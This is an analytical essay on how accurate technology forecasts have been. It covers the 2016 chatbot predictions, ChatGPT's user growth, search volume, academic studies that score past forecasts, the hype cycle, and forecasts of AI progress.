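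### What Microsoft and Facebook predicted

On 30 March 2016 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a developer conference that he thought "Conversation as a Platform" could have "as profound an impact as the previous platform shifts have had", meaning the graphical screen, the Web and touch on phones. According to the transcript (Nadella and Myerson, 2016), he described bots as "like new applications". The television station KSDK quoted him in a shorter form, "Bots are the new apps", and Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) used almost the same words four months later.

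In the demonstration, Microsoft's assistant Cortana blocked out dates in an employee's calendar and brought in a Westin Hotels bot, which booked her a room in Dublin. Nadella gave no numbers and no date beyond "the years to come", so his prediction can't be scored. He admitted that Tay, a social chatbot Microsoft had released the week before, had gone wrong. Users had quickly got it to post racist messages.

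Facebook opened its Messenger app to other companies' bots on 12 April 2016. Rosenberg (2016), in *How To Build Bots for Messenger*, told developers that they could reach more than 900 million people a month. "I don't know anyone who likes calling businesses," Mark Zuckerberg said at the launch, according to International Business Times' *Facebook's Zuckerberg Releases Messenger Platform With Bot Store And Live Video API*. He added that people shouldn't have to download a new app to avoid calling. Facebook's *Messenger Platform* (2016) also told developers that the people they wanted to reach were already on Messenger.

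CNN was one of the first partners, and *Business Insider* and the *Wall Street Journal* announced bots soon afterwards. Nieman Lab (2016), which covers the news industry, thought the bots' main appeal was that they worked inside "the existing chat environment you're already addicted to", so publishers didn't need to persuade anyone to form a new habit. This was the installed-base argument again, and it was correct that chat apps already had many users.

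### The forecasts with numbers

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, published ten predictions in October 2016 (Gartner, 2016) and another about phone assistants that December. It later published a forecast about company budgets (Gartner, 2017).

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: 20 percent of brands will abandon their mobile apps by 2019 | 2016 | Bots did not replace apps |
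| Gartner: 20 percent of all smartphone interactions will go through assistants by 2019 | 2016 | Almost certainly far too high |
| Gartner: 30 percent of web browsing sessions will take place without a screen by 2020 | 2016 | Almost certainly far too high |
| Gartner: more than half of enterprises will spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps by 2021 | 2017 | Probably too high, but hard to check |
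| Juniper Research: chatbots will save over $8 billion a year by 2022 | 2017 | Hard to check |
| Juniper Research: bots will complete over 75 percent of health enquiries and over 90 percent of banking enquiries without a human by 2022 | 2017 | Hard to check |

Gartner's own survey should have raised doubts about its forecast that assistants would handle 20 percent of all smartphone interactions. The survey found that 42 percent of American respondents had used an assistant on their phones in the previous three months. For the forecast to come true at that level of adoption, those people would have had to do nearly half of everything on their phones through an assistant. The survey was good evidence of how many people used assistants, but the forecast also depended on how often they used them.

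The most quoted prediction was that by 2020 the average person would talk to bots more often than to their spouse, according to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. Gartner's press release does not include it. CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017* reports that Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer said it "somewhat tongue in cheek", while IT World Canada repeated it without that qualification. It would be unfair to count it among Gartner's serious misses.

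Juniper's savings forecast has a number and a date but is still very hard to score, because nobody can observe what the same enquiries would have cost without bots. Its arithmetic is easier to examine. Juniper expected each enquiry to save 50 to 70 cents, so saving $8 billion a year would take 11 to 16 billion successful enquiries. It put the savings in 2017 at $20 million, which would have had to more than triple every year to reach the forecast.

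A year later Juniper estimated savings of $6 billion for 2018 and forecast $11 billion for 2023, according to MacTech (2018). Savings can hardly have grown 300-fold in a year, so the firm must have changed how it counted. Its forecasts for the early 2020s changed much less, which suggests they never depended much on its estimate of current savings.

That August, Gartner (2022) similarly forecast that conversational AI would cut call centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026, or about $4,700 for each of the 17 million agents it counted worldwide. That forecast is now due and has the same problem.

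### Why people did not use the bots of 2016

Juniper estimated that health bots completed 12 percent of their conversations without handing over to a person in 2017, and forecast that this would rise to 75 percent within five years. If a conversation takes five steps and the bot must get each one right, it would have to go from getting about 65 percent of steps right to more than 94 percent. On that assumption, Juniper was forecasting that errors would fall from about one step in three to one in eighteen, using technology that relied on developers guessing what people would say.

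Messenger bots also did badly. In February 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that they could handle only about 30 percent of requests without human help. A customer who expects a bot to fail seven times out of ten will use the company's website, where buttons show what is possible. Quartz reports that David Marcus, who ran Messenger, had hoped for something more natural than typed commands, combined with ordinary on-screen controls.

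Some of the best-known services closed. In January 2018 Facebook shut M, an assistant inside Messenger that passed difficult requests to human staff. Quartz closed its news app, which imitated a text conversation, in 2019, and Microsoft withdrew Cortana's phone apps in 2021. These closures don't prove that there was no demand for chatbots, since M's human staff were expensive and Quartz's app let users choose from only a few scripted replies.

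Companies kept installing bots anyway, because a bot costs less than a person on the phone. Gartner (2022) surveyed 50 customer-service managers early that year and found that 54 percent used some kind of chatbot or similar system, though many struggled to measure whether it was worth the money. That July the firm forecast that chatbots would be the main customer-service channel for about a quarter of organisations by 2027. This was far more modest than the predictions of 2016, and sensible given what chatbots could do then, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

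### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. The company has since announced user numbers every few months, but its definition of a user has varied.

| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | Weekly users |
| July 2026 | More than 1 billion | "Active users" of all OpenAI's products |
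| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users, which OpenAI called "collective" |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | Weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying |

The first and fifth figures come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, the second from Tech Digest and the third from Search Engine Land's *OpenAI*. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the July figure includes people who use only the company's programming tool. The December figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. About eleven in twelve users do not pay.

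ChatGPT took around 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, according to The News in Data, compared with 49 months for TikTok and 103 for Facebook to reach a billion monthly users. A monthly count includes people who come back only once a month, so the comparison understates how quickly ChatGPT grew relative to the other two. BNN Bloomberg says that Facebook took six years, presumably counting from 2006, when it opened to everyone, rather than from its launch at Harvard in 2004.

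Two rivals reached a billion monthly users sooner, by their companies' own counts. Meta AI took 20 months and Google's Gemini about 41, but both come with products that billions of people already use. Someone who taps the Meta AI button in WhatsApp once a month counts as a user, even if they weren't looking for a chatbot.

Independent estimates can differ a lot from company figures. In May 2026, Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users, while the measurement firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Google's count was 750 million in February, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it reached a billion by October, up 350 million in a year. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million. xAI counted 117 million for Grok in March.

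People also kept using ChatGPT, whereas citizens band radio and Viewtron had failed to keep their users. ChatGPT's users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to Blake's *Google should be worried*, or about 25 a week for each of the 700 million weekly users. A study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, summarised by Tech Digest, found that looking for information, practical guidance and writing made up 77 percent of them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, according to Search Engine Journal. A novelty effect lasts weeks, so it can't explain any of this use.

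### Who expected it

These Gartner and Juniper forecasts were all about bots that answered on a company's behalf, or assistants such as Siri that set alarms and played music, not chatbots that could discuss anything. Even Gartner's two forecasts from the summer of 2022 dealt only with customer service.

Nadella came closest. He had said that human language would become the main way of using a computer, which fairly describes what ChatGPT's users do. But he expected many separate bots, one for each business, with an assistant such as Cortana choosing among them. He also kept backing the idea, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, though a large company's investment is weak evidence of how likely he thought success was.

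Researchers provided the best grounds for a forecast. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that language models' ability to predict text improved smoothly and regularly as developers gave them more data and computing power. Anyone who trusted that trend could predict that chatbots would soon understand far more of what people typed. The trend did not show how many people would use them, and OpenAI itself released ChatGPT as a "research preview".

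Forecasting became easier once ChatGPT had taken off. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*) and reached that number about eight months late. It had 900 million the following February, so it missed its target by something over 10 percent, a small error compared with those of the videotex forecasts.

### Did chatbots shrink search?

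In February, Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026. Its analyst Alan Antin argued that chatbots were becoming "substitute answer engines" for questions people would otherwise type into Google.

The forecast that searches would fall by 25 percent was wrong. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai has an interest in saying so, but the company's accounts are consistent with his claim. Search revenue rose 12 percent over the year, and Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that clicks on advertisements rose 8 percent. Other search engines have only about 10 percent of the world market, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. Even if they had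 lost all their users, Google's searches would have had to fall by about 17 percent for total searches to fall by 25 percent.

Advertisements on Google still bring in more money each year, although Gartner, which was advising the marketers who buy them, predicted that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots. Gartner might reply that Google now answers many searches with AI, so these are no longer "traditional". Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary searches. But this reply would not defend Gartner's prediction about search marketing.

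Gartner did better on how many questions people would ask chatbots. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. If all these queries would otherwise have gone to Google, ChatGPT has taken about one in six, or 17 percent, of the queries Google could have had, and other chatbots have taken some more. But many of these queries probably wouldn't have gone to Google at all.

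The comparison also depends on what counts as a search. Fry counts one each time ChatGPT looks something up on the Web to answer a question, and OpenAI has not explained how it compared the totals, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Ahrefs, a firm that sells tools to search marketers, had earlier tried three definitions on the same 2.5 billion daily messages. ChatGPT had 4 percent of Google's volume when Ahrefs counted only requests for facts, products and recipes, 9 percent when it added requests for advice, and 12 percent when it counted everything that people used to type into Google.

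Gartner wrongly assumed that search engines and chatbots would compete for a fixed number of questions. Graphite, which has an interest in search because it helps companies get noticed in search results, found that use of both was growing. Forecasters had made the same error about MP3 players and, long before, about horses and railways.

Some people doubted Gartner's forecast when it came out. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* pointed out that Microsoft's Bing had barely gained market share in 2023 despite adding a chatbot. Search Engine Journal objected that Gartner assumed search engines would stay the same. It was right, since Google put AI answers into its own results. The same article argued that AI answers were too expensive to replace search because each cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. This argument treated an early price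 as permanent, as Preece and the mobile phone forecasters had done. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024) reported a poll in which only 20 percent of search marketers expected search volume to stay the same.

### Getting the news from a chatbot

Chatbots have been much less successful as a source of news. The Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries in 2025 found that 7 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, used one for news each week. In the United States that year, the Pew Research Center found that 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and 2 percent did so often. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then, so most were using it for other purposes.

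These percentages are far higher than any the news bots of 2016 are known to have reached, and they may understate the change, because a person who asks ChatGPT what a new tax means for them may not think of the answer as news. Fry says people increasingly ask it about subjects that need current information, including people, places, money and health. People were looking for information in 24 percent of conversations in July 2025, up from 14 percent a year earlier, according to Tech Digest.

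The 2016 prediction for publishers was that readers would chat with a publisher's own bot. Instead, the use of other companies' chatbots has grown, and these may answer from a publisher's reporting without sending the reader to its site.

### Early or wrong?

ChatGPT was free and needed no new device, which helps explain why it spread so quickly once people wanted it. Those advantages don't explain why people wanted it and not the earlier Messenger bots, which were also free and were easier to reach. 900 million people already had the Messenger app, while ChatGPT's first users had to visit a new website and create an account.

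The difference between the chatbots of 2016 and those that spread after 2022 was whether the technology worked. The earlier bots understood only what their developers had listed, so they were useful for just a few tasks, which websites already did well. A language model can attempt almost anything a person types. One chatbot therefore replaced the hundreds of separate bots that users would have had to find, and people could discover uses for it that nobody had planned, as teenagers had with text messages.

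Zuckerberg was early but right that an assistant could spread fast among people who already had the app. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users largely through the messaging apps he had wanted to fill with bots in 2016. He was wrong about how people would use it, because he expected them to use it to avoid phoning businesses and they mostly used it for other things. Being early does not excuse the Gartner and Juniper forecasts, because they gave dates, and a company that had moved its budget from apps to bots by 2021 would have wasted most of the money.

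Sceptics had a strong case in 2018. Bots failed at most of what people asked, websites did the same jobs better, and nothing in the forecasts explained how the failure rate would fall so fast. Sceptics who said the forecasts would miss their dates were right. But these failures didn't show that people don't want to talk to computers, because the bots couldn't hold a conversation. There was some evidence that people did want to, since Microsoft had reported in 2016 that 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, a bot made purely for chatting.

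A careful sceptic could have named evidence that would change their mind, such as a bot giving a useful answer to a question its developers had not foreseen. OpenAI's GPT-3 could often do that in 2020, though at first only approved developers could try it. A sceptic watching for this would have had more than two years' warning of ChatGPT, but no good way to forecast a billion users.

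## What separated accurate forecasts from hyped ones

Famous cases can't show how often forecasters are right, so some researchers have scored every item on a complete list of old predictions, including those nobody had mentioned for decades.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate these predictions on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (remarkable and correct) to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent received an average rating of "Okay" or better and were counted as accurate.

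The judges gave some of their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their lowest to human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields, including health, defence and materials. About 80 percent of the predictions in computers and communications were accurate, and no other field did better than about 50 percent. He thought this was because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

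The 45 percent looks worse beside Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They may only have meant that each innovation had a good chance of happening, but Muehlhauser (2016) doubts this in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Kahn and Wiener followed their 100 predictions with 25 "less likely" ones, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If those 25 were less likely than the main list, each item on the main list must have seemed more than 83 percent likely. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were very overconfident. Untrained people answering general-knowledge questions do much better, because they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

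Muehlhauser also warns against reading too much into the 45 percent. Some predictions, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges disagreed about them. There is also no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Large companies already used computers by then, so predicting that businesses would use them widely may have been easy.

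*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on their way to coming true. Experts were only slightly more accurate than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as one would expect if each step from a technology to its effects adds a chance of error. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

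### How close counts as right

Most technology forecasts name a year, but the predicted event seldom happens in exactly that year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it would count as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

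The typical videotex forecast fails under this rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1983 that 9 million American homes would be online in 1990. The horizon is seven years, so the forecast passes if the number reached 9 million between about 1988 and 1992. It probably reached that level around 1995 or 1996. The Institute for the Future's 1982 forecast that 40 percent of households would have videotex by 2000 has an 18-year horizon, which allows any date from about 1995 to 2005. It passes easily if the Internet counts as videotex.

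Long-range forecasts did badly even with this leeway. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the success rate in the Fye study was 38 to 39 percent for horizons of up to ten years and only 14 percent for longer ones. The study also found that forecast events were as likely to arrive early as late. Most media forecasts, by contrast, were too optimistic.

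In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, later applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents on subjects including technology, population and the economy. Researchers could check 435 of them, and 152 of those, or 35 percent, passed. The rate was 34 percent for forecasts made ten years ahead, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20. Of the 32 forecasts checked from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 passed.

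Therefore, 14 percent looks too low as a general figure for long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose the 16 documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain the better result. The later study included no forecasts with horizons under ten years, so it doesn't contradict the finding that short-range forecasts do better than long-range ones.

Both studies also compared forecasting methods. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, and forecasts that relied on expert opinion 16 percent. But all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, so the difference may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general. Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but that numerical methods were better at predicting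 when.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included a novel, a magazine article and a series of Army studies. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 for entirely false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. The 38 predictions about collecting, moving or processing information averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it resembles the one Albright found. Forecasts about computers were also more accurate than average in the Fye study.

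The scoring was generous. A prediction counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. The two authors also left out vague predictions and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they regard as a serious limitation. Under their loosest measure, a prediction was correct if researchers were merely still making progress in the predicted direction. The promoters of interactive television would have met that standard, as 89 percent of the predictions did.

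### Why communications forecasts did well and media forecasts badly

Albright's 80 percent accuracy figure for computers and communications is hard to square with the failures of videotex and the Picturephone. One item on the 1967 list, "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers," explains most of the difference. Albright's judges rated it among the top four predictions, but Link Resources forecast that the same service would have 1.8 million American subscribers by 1985, when it had none.

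Kahn and Wiener's forecast required only that satellite broadcasting become possible within 33 years. Link Resources' forecast required a company to raise the money, launch the service and sign up 1.8 million households, all within two years. Mullins makes the same distinction between a technology being possible and being widely used. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but one that they would be commonplace by then did not.

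As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80 percent of predicted capabilities arrive on time and that a third of those sell as well as predicted. Someone forecasting capabilities would be right 80 percent of the time, and someone forecasting sales about 27 percent of the time, even if both understood the technology equally well. Jesse Schell's predictions about virtual reality were likewise more accurate for capabilities than for sales.

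Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology was ready, rather than whether it was adopted, because adoption also depends on competition and the market. This makes sense for an army deciding what to research, but a publisher or a cable company has to forecast the market, so a high score for readiness should not reassure it much.

One set of adoption forecasts seems to have done better. The TechCast project estimated when many technologies would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries, and reported that its ten-year forecasts were typically accurate to within one to three years. But the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent. The reported accuracy may also leave out technologies that never reached that level, because an error in years can't be calculated for them.

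### Does the hype cycle predict anything?

Gartner tries to use hype in forecasting with a chart called the hype cycle, which plots expectations of a new technology over time as a curve with five phases. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, excitement rises to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", and early users' complaints bring on a "Trough of Disillusionment". Organisations then work out how to use the technology, and it becomes mainstream. Placing a technology on the curve amounts to predicting what will happen to it next.

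The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle curve is thin. Dedehayir and Steinert were still looking for evidence of it in *The hype cycle model* (2016), nearly twenty years after Gartner introduced it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have tested the model systematically with real-time data. Researchers have tried to infer the phases from web traffic or event attendance, but neither directly measures what people expect.

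In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of the charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said their predictions had held up "Not that well". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary of his conclusions, many of the technologies died, and others made progress unnoticed. The charts also missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream. This is one investor's reading, not a formal study, but he checked complete charts, which is better than picking out examples that fit.

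The hype cycle curve always ends in recovery, so it doesn't account for technologies that fail. Citizens band radio peaked, lost nine tenths of its users and never recovered. A company whose product is selling badly can use the same curve to argue that it is in the trough and will recover next. Some products also skip phases. *When Media Are New* points out that e-mail spread without hype. ChatGPT's user numbers have shown no trough so far.

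The chatbots that caused excitement in 2016 and disappointment by 2018 used different technology from those that reached mass use after 2022, so chatbots fit the curve less well than they seem to. Counting ChatGPT as the recovery of the Messenger bots would also mean counting the Internet as the recovery of videotex, and the curve could then explain almost any failure.

### Thirteen forecasts compared

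The table compares 13 forecasts on six features that might distinguish good forecasts from bad ones before anyone knows the result. "Costs falling" refers to the cost of the necessary equipment. A forecaster is "partly" independent if it sold research or advice but did not make the product. "Based on behaviour" means that the forecaster could see people already buying or regularly using the product, or something very close to it, and did not have to rely on what people said they would do.

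| Forecast | Result | Years ahead | Costs falling | Independent | Based on behaviour | Uses equipment people own | Cheaper or simpler rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers, Link Resources, 1988 | About 10 percent too high | 2 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Video on demand, SRI, 1993 | Right: under 2 million | 4 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Internet users, Cerf, 1994 | Somewhat too low | 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
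| Console and PC headsets, Deloitte, 2016 | Right | Under 1 | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way videotex, Institute for the Future, 1982 | Right only if the Internet counts | 18 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| State-run school radio, Morgan, 1932 | Far too high | 10–20 | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Satellite television, Link Resources, 1983 | 1.8 million forecast, none subscribed | 2 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
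| Videotex, six forecasts, 1980s | At least seven times too high | About 5–8 | Yes | Not known | No | No | Yes |
| Interactive television, Time Warner, 1995 | Closed at about 4,000 homes | 3 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Phone assistants, Gartner, 2016 | Almost certainly far too high | 3 | Already free | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| All VR and AR headsets, Goldman Sachs, 2016 | About 30 times too high | 9 | Unclear | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
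| Mobile phones, the 900,000 forecast, early 1980s | Over 100 times too low | Almost 20 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Mobile phones, five organisations, 1995 | At least 40 percent too low | 5 | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no column for a stated chance of failure because none of these forecasters is known to have published one. Goldman Sachs came closest, with slow, base and fast scenarios, but even its slow scenario was too high. Forecasters who give probabilities are more honest and easier to score, but they publish so rarely about new media that it is impossible to say whether they are also more accurate.

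### Which features hold up

Evidence from behaviour best distinguishes the accurate forecasts from the hyped ones. The four forecasts with a "yes" in that column were all reasonably close, and the least accurate of them, the 1995 mobile phone forecasts, were too low by a factor of two or three. Five of the six with a "no" missed by a factor of seven or more, or predicted a major service that never appeared. The exception is the Institute for the Future's forecast, which came true through a different product.

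The behaviour has to last, though, and with citizens band radio and Viewtron it did not. For forecasts of users rather than revenue, repeated use matters more than payment, since most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Stated intentions can also be accurate when people can already try what they are deciding about, as was the case with American firms' plans to use AI.

A short horizon helps less than one might expect. Of the six forecasts that looked four years ahead or less, three were badly wrong. All three predicted large numbers for something that few people yet used regularly. The three good ones either concerned a product that was already selling well or predicted small sales. A forecaster probably gains more from waiting until a product has taken off than from predicting for a nearer date. But takeoff is much easier to recognise afterwards, as the people who projected rapid growth for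 subscription television found out.

A useful baseline is the forecast that nothing will change. Vartanova and colleagues found that assuming in 2022 that ownership of 65 consumer technologies would stay the same would have given an average error of only 3.2 percentage points in 2025. A model using only the 2022 figures and each product's age had an average error of 2.6 points. A short-range forecast that comes within three points of the truth may therefore show no skill.

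Steadily falling costs are a good sign that a capability will arrive. Albright's and Kott and Perconti's results both fit this, though Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for their gap far from obvious. But falling costs don't show which product people will buy, or when. Eight of the 13 forecasts have a "yes" for falling costs, and some of those were accurate, some much too high and some much too low. Boxes for interactive television became cheap, for example, but Time Warner's network still failed.

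Once a product is selling, forecasters may tend to expect too little from a cost trend. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that the standard way of fitting an S-shaped curve tends to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. Mobile phone forecasters made this mistake in the early 1990s.

The thesis offers a better method, based on 120 past growth curves, which gives a range of outcomes instead of a single line. When tested on early data from past technologies, its ranges contained the actual results about as often as they should. The ranges can be very wide. For solar power in 2050, the middle forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, and the 90 percent range runs from 13 to 470. Because Wagenvoort's data had to include complete S-curves, the method can estimate how far a successful technology will spread, but not whether a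 new one will succeed.

A forecaster's independence is a weaker guide to accuracy. Vinton Cerf had helped to design the Internet, and his forecast was close. Motorola and AT&T had reason to hope for a large mobile phone market, yet their 1995 forecasts were too low. SRI's forecast disappointed the people who paid for it, which suggests a better test. Such forecasts deserve extra weight because bias can't explain them.

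A service that runs on equipment people already own is easier to adopt, but people still need a reason to use it. Existing equipment helped the Web in the 1990s and ChatGPT after 2022. The phone assistants in Gartner's forecast and the Messenger bots had the same advantage but fell short of predictions. Mobile phones and DVD players spread quickly even though everyone had to buy a new device.

Nearly every new product has a cheaper or simpler rival, so the last column can't distinguish accurate forecasts from hyped ones. A forecaster has to estimate how much of the product's value the rival already provides. The telephone provided nearly all the value of the Picturephone, while the pager provided only part of the value of a mobile phone, and the rest became more important as phones got cheaper.

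Ease of use was not one of the six features, but it may deserve its own column. When Vartanova and colleagues predicted ownership from people's ratings, ease of use had more weight than usefulness, enjoyment or social approval, and the same was true of ratings from both AI models. This evidence depends less on which famous cases are chosen because it covers 65 products, some of them rare. However, people may rate a product as easy to use because many of their friends already have one.

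### How far to trust a rule found afterwards

Anyone who fills in a table like this already knows how the forecasts turned out, and that can influence doubtful entries. A critic might reasonably change Gartner's "partly" under behaviour to "yes", since Gartner's own survey showed that many Americans already used phone assistants, and that change would give behaviour a clear counterexample.

Even if every entry is correct, a meaningless feature will often seem to predict accuracy by chance when there are so few forecasts. Suppose someone scores ten forecasts on seven features that have nothing to do with accuracy, so that each entry is like a coin toss. Any one feature has about a 5.5 percent chance of matching the results in at least eight of the ten cases, and the chance that at least one of the seven will do so is about one in three.

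Mullins also failed to find a rule in a larger sample of 423 forecasts. None of the models tried could predict which forecasts would be accurate from their method, time horizon, subject and three other attributes. Those attributes did not include whether people were already using the product, so the result is not evidence against that feature, but it is a good reason to doubt any neat formula drawn from 13 cases.

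The features that are easiest to defend have support from outside the table. Three separate collections found that forecasts about computers or information technology did better than others. Albright attributes his result to falling costs and growing capabilities, a trend he says was already apparent in 1967, before every forecast in the table except Morgan's. Relying on behaviour is justified partly by logic, since a forecaster who can already see regular users has fewer steps left to guess. The argument for distrusting forecasters with a stake in the outcome is weaker than it first appears, and it rests mainly on how companies commission and publish forecasts.

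A fairer test would fill in the columns for forecasts whose dates have not arrived and score them later. The 2027 ownership forecasts by Vartanova and colleagues allow something like this because they are already in print, but they will be hard to score. For an AI wristband that listens to its owner's conversations, the forecast is 0.6 percent using one model's ratings and 1.4 percent using the other's. In a survey the size of the original, that is about four owners versus nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

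## Judging current claims about AI adoption and impact

A prediction that AI will soon replace office workers depends on all four claims in the chain, just as a prediction about school laptops does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is also a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how fast it will spread. The record so far differs a lot from one claim to the next.

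### What AI can do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, AI company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

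| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | Todd: 32 percent | 94 percent by September |
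| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours of a skilled person's work | Reached in April |
| First solution by AI of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

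In December 2024, the researchers expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low, and both probably apply to other people's forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent, so someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points in the next interval will soon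 be forecasting far too low.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had already argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had some reason to find that others had been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found less underestimation. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for two other tests were fairly close. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. These results don't support the view that people had expected too much, but they do suggest that a well-informed group can forecast test scores about a year ahead.

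The company leaders' result counts against dismissing every forecast from someone with a stake in it. Superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, did worst. Leaders benefit from high forecasts, but they also know about their unreleased models and how much computing power they have ordered, much as headset makers knew which components were coming. Todd suggests a smaller correction, which is to read "in six months" as six to 18 months. That is still a large error in timing, because under the rule Fye and colleagues used, an event forecast for six months ahead must happen within about four to eight months to count as a success.

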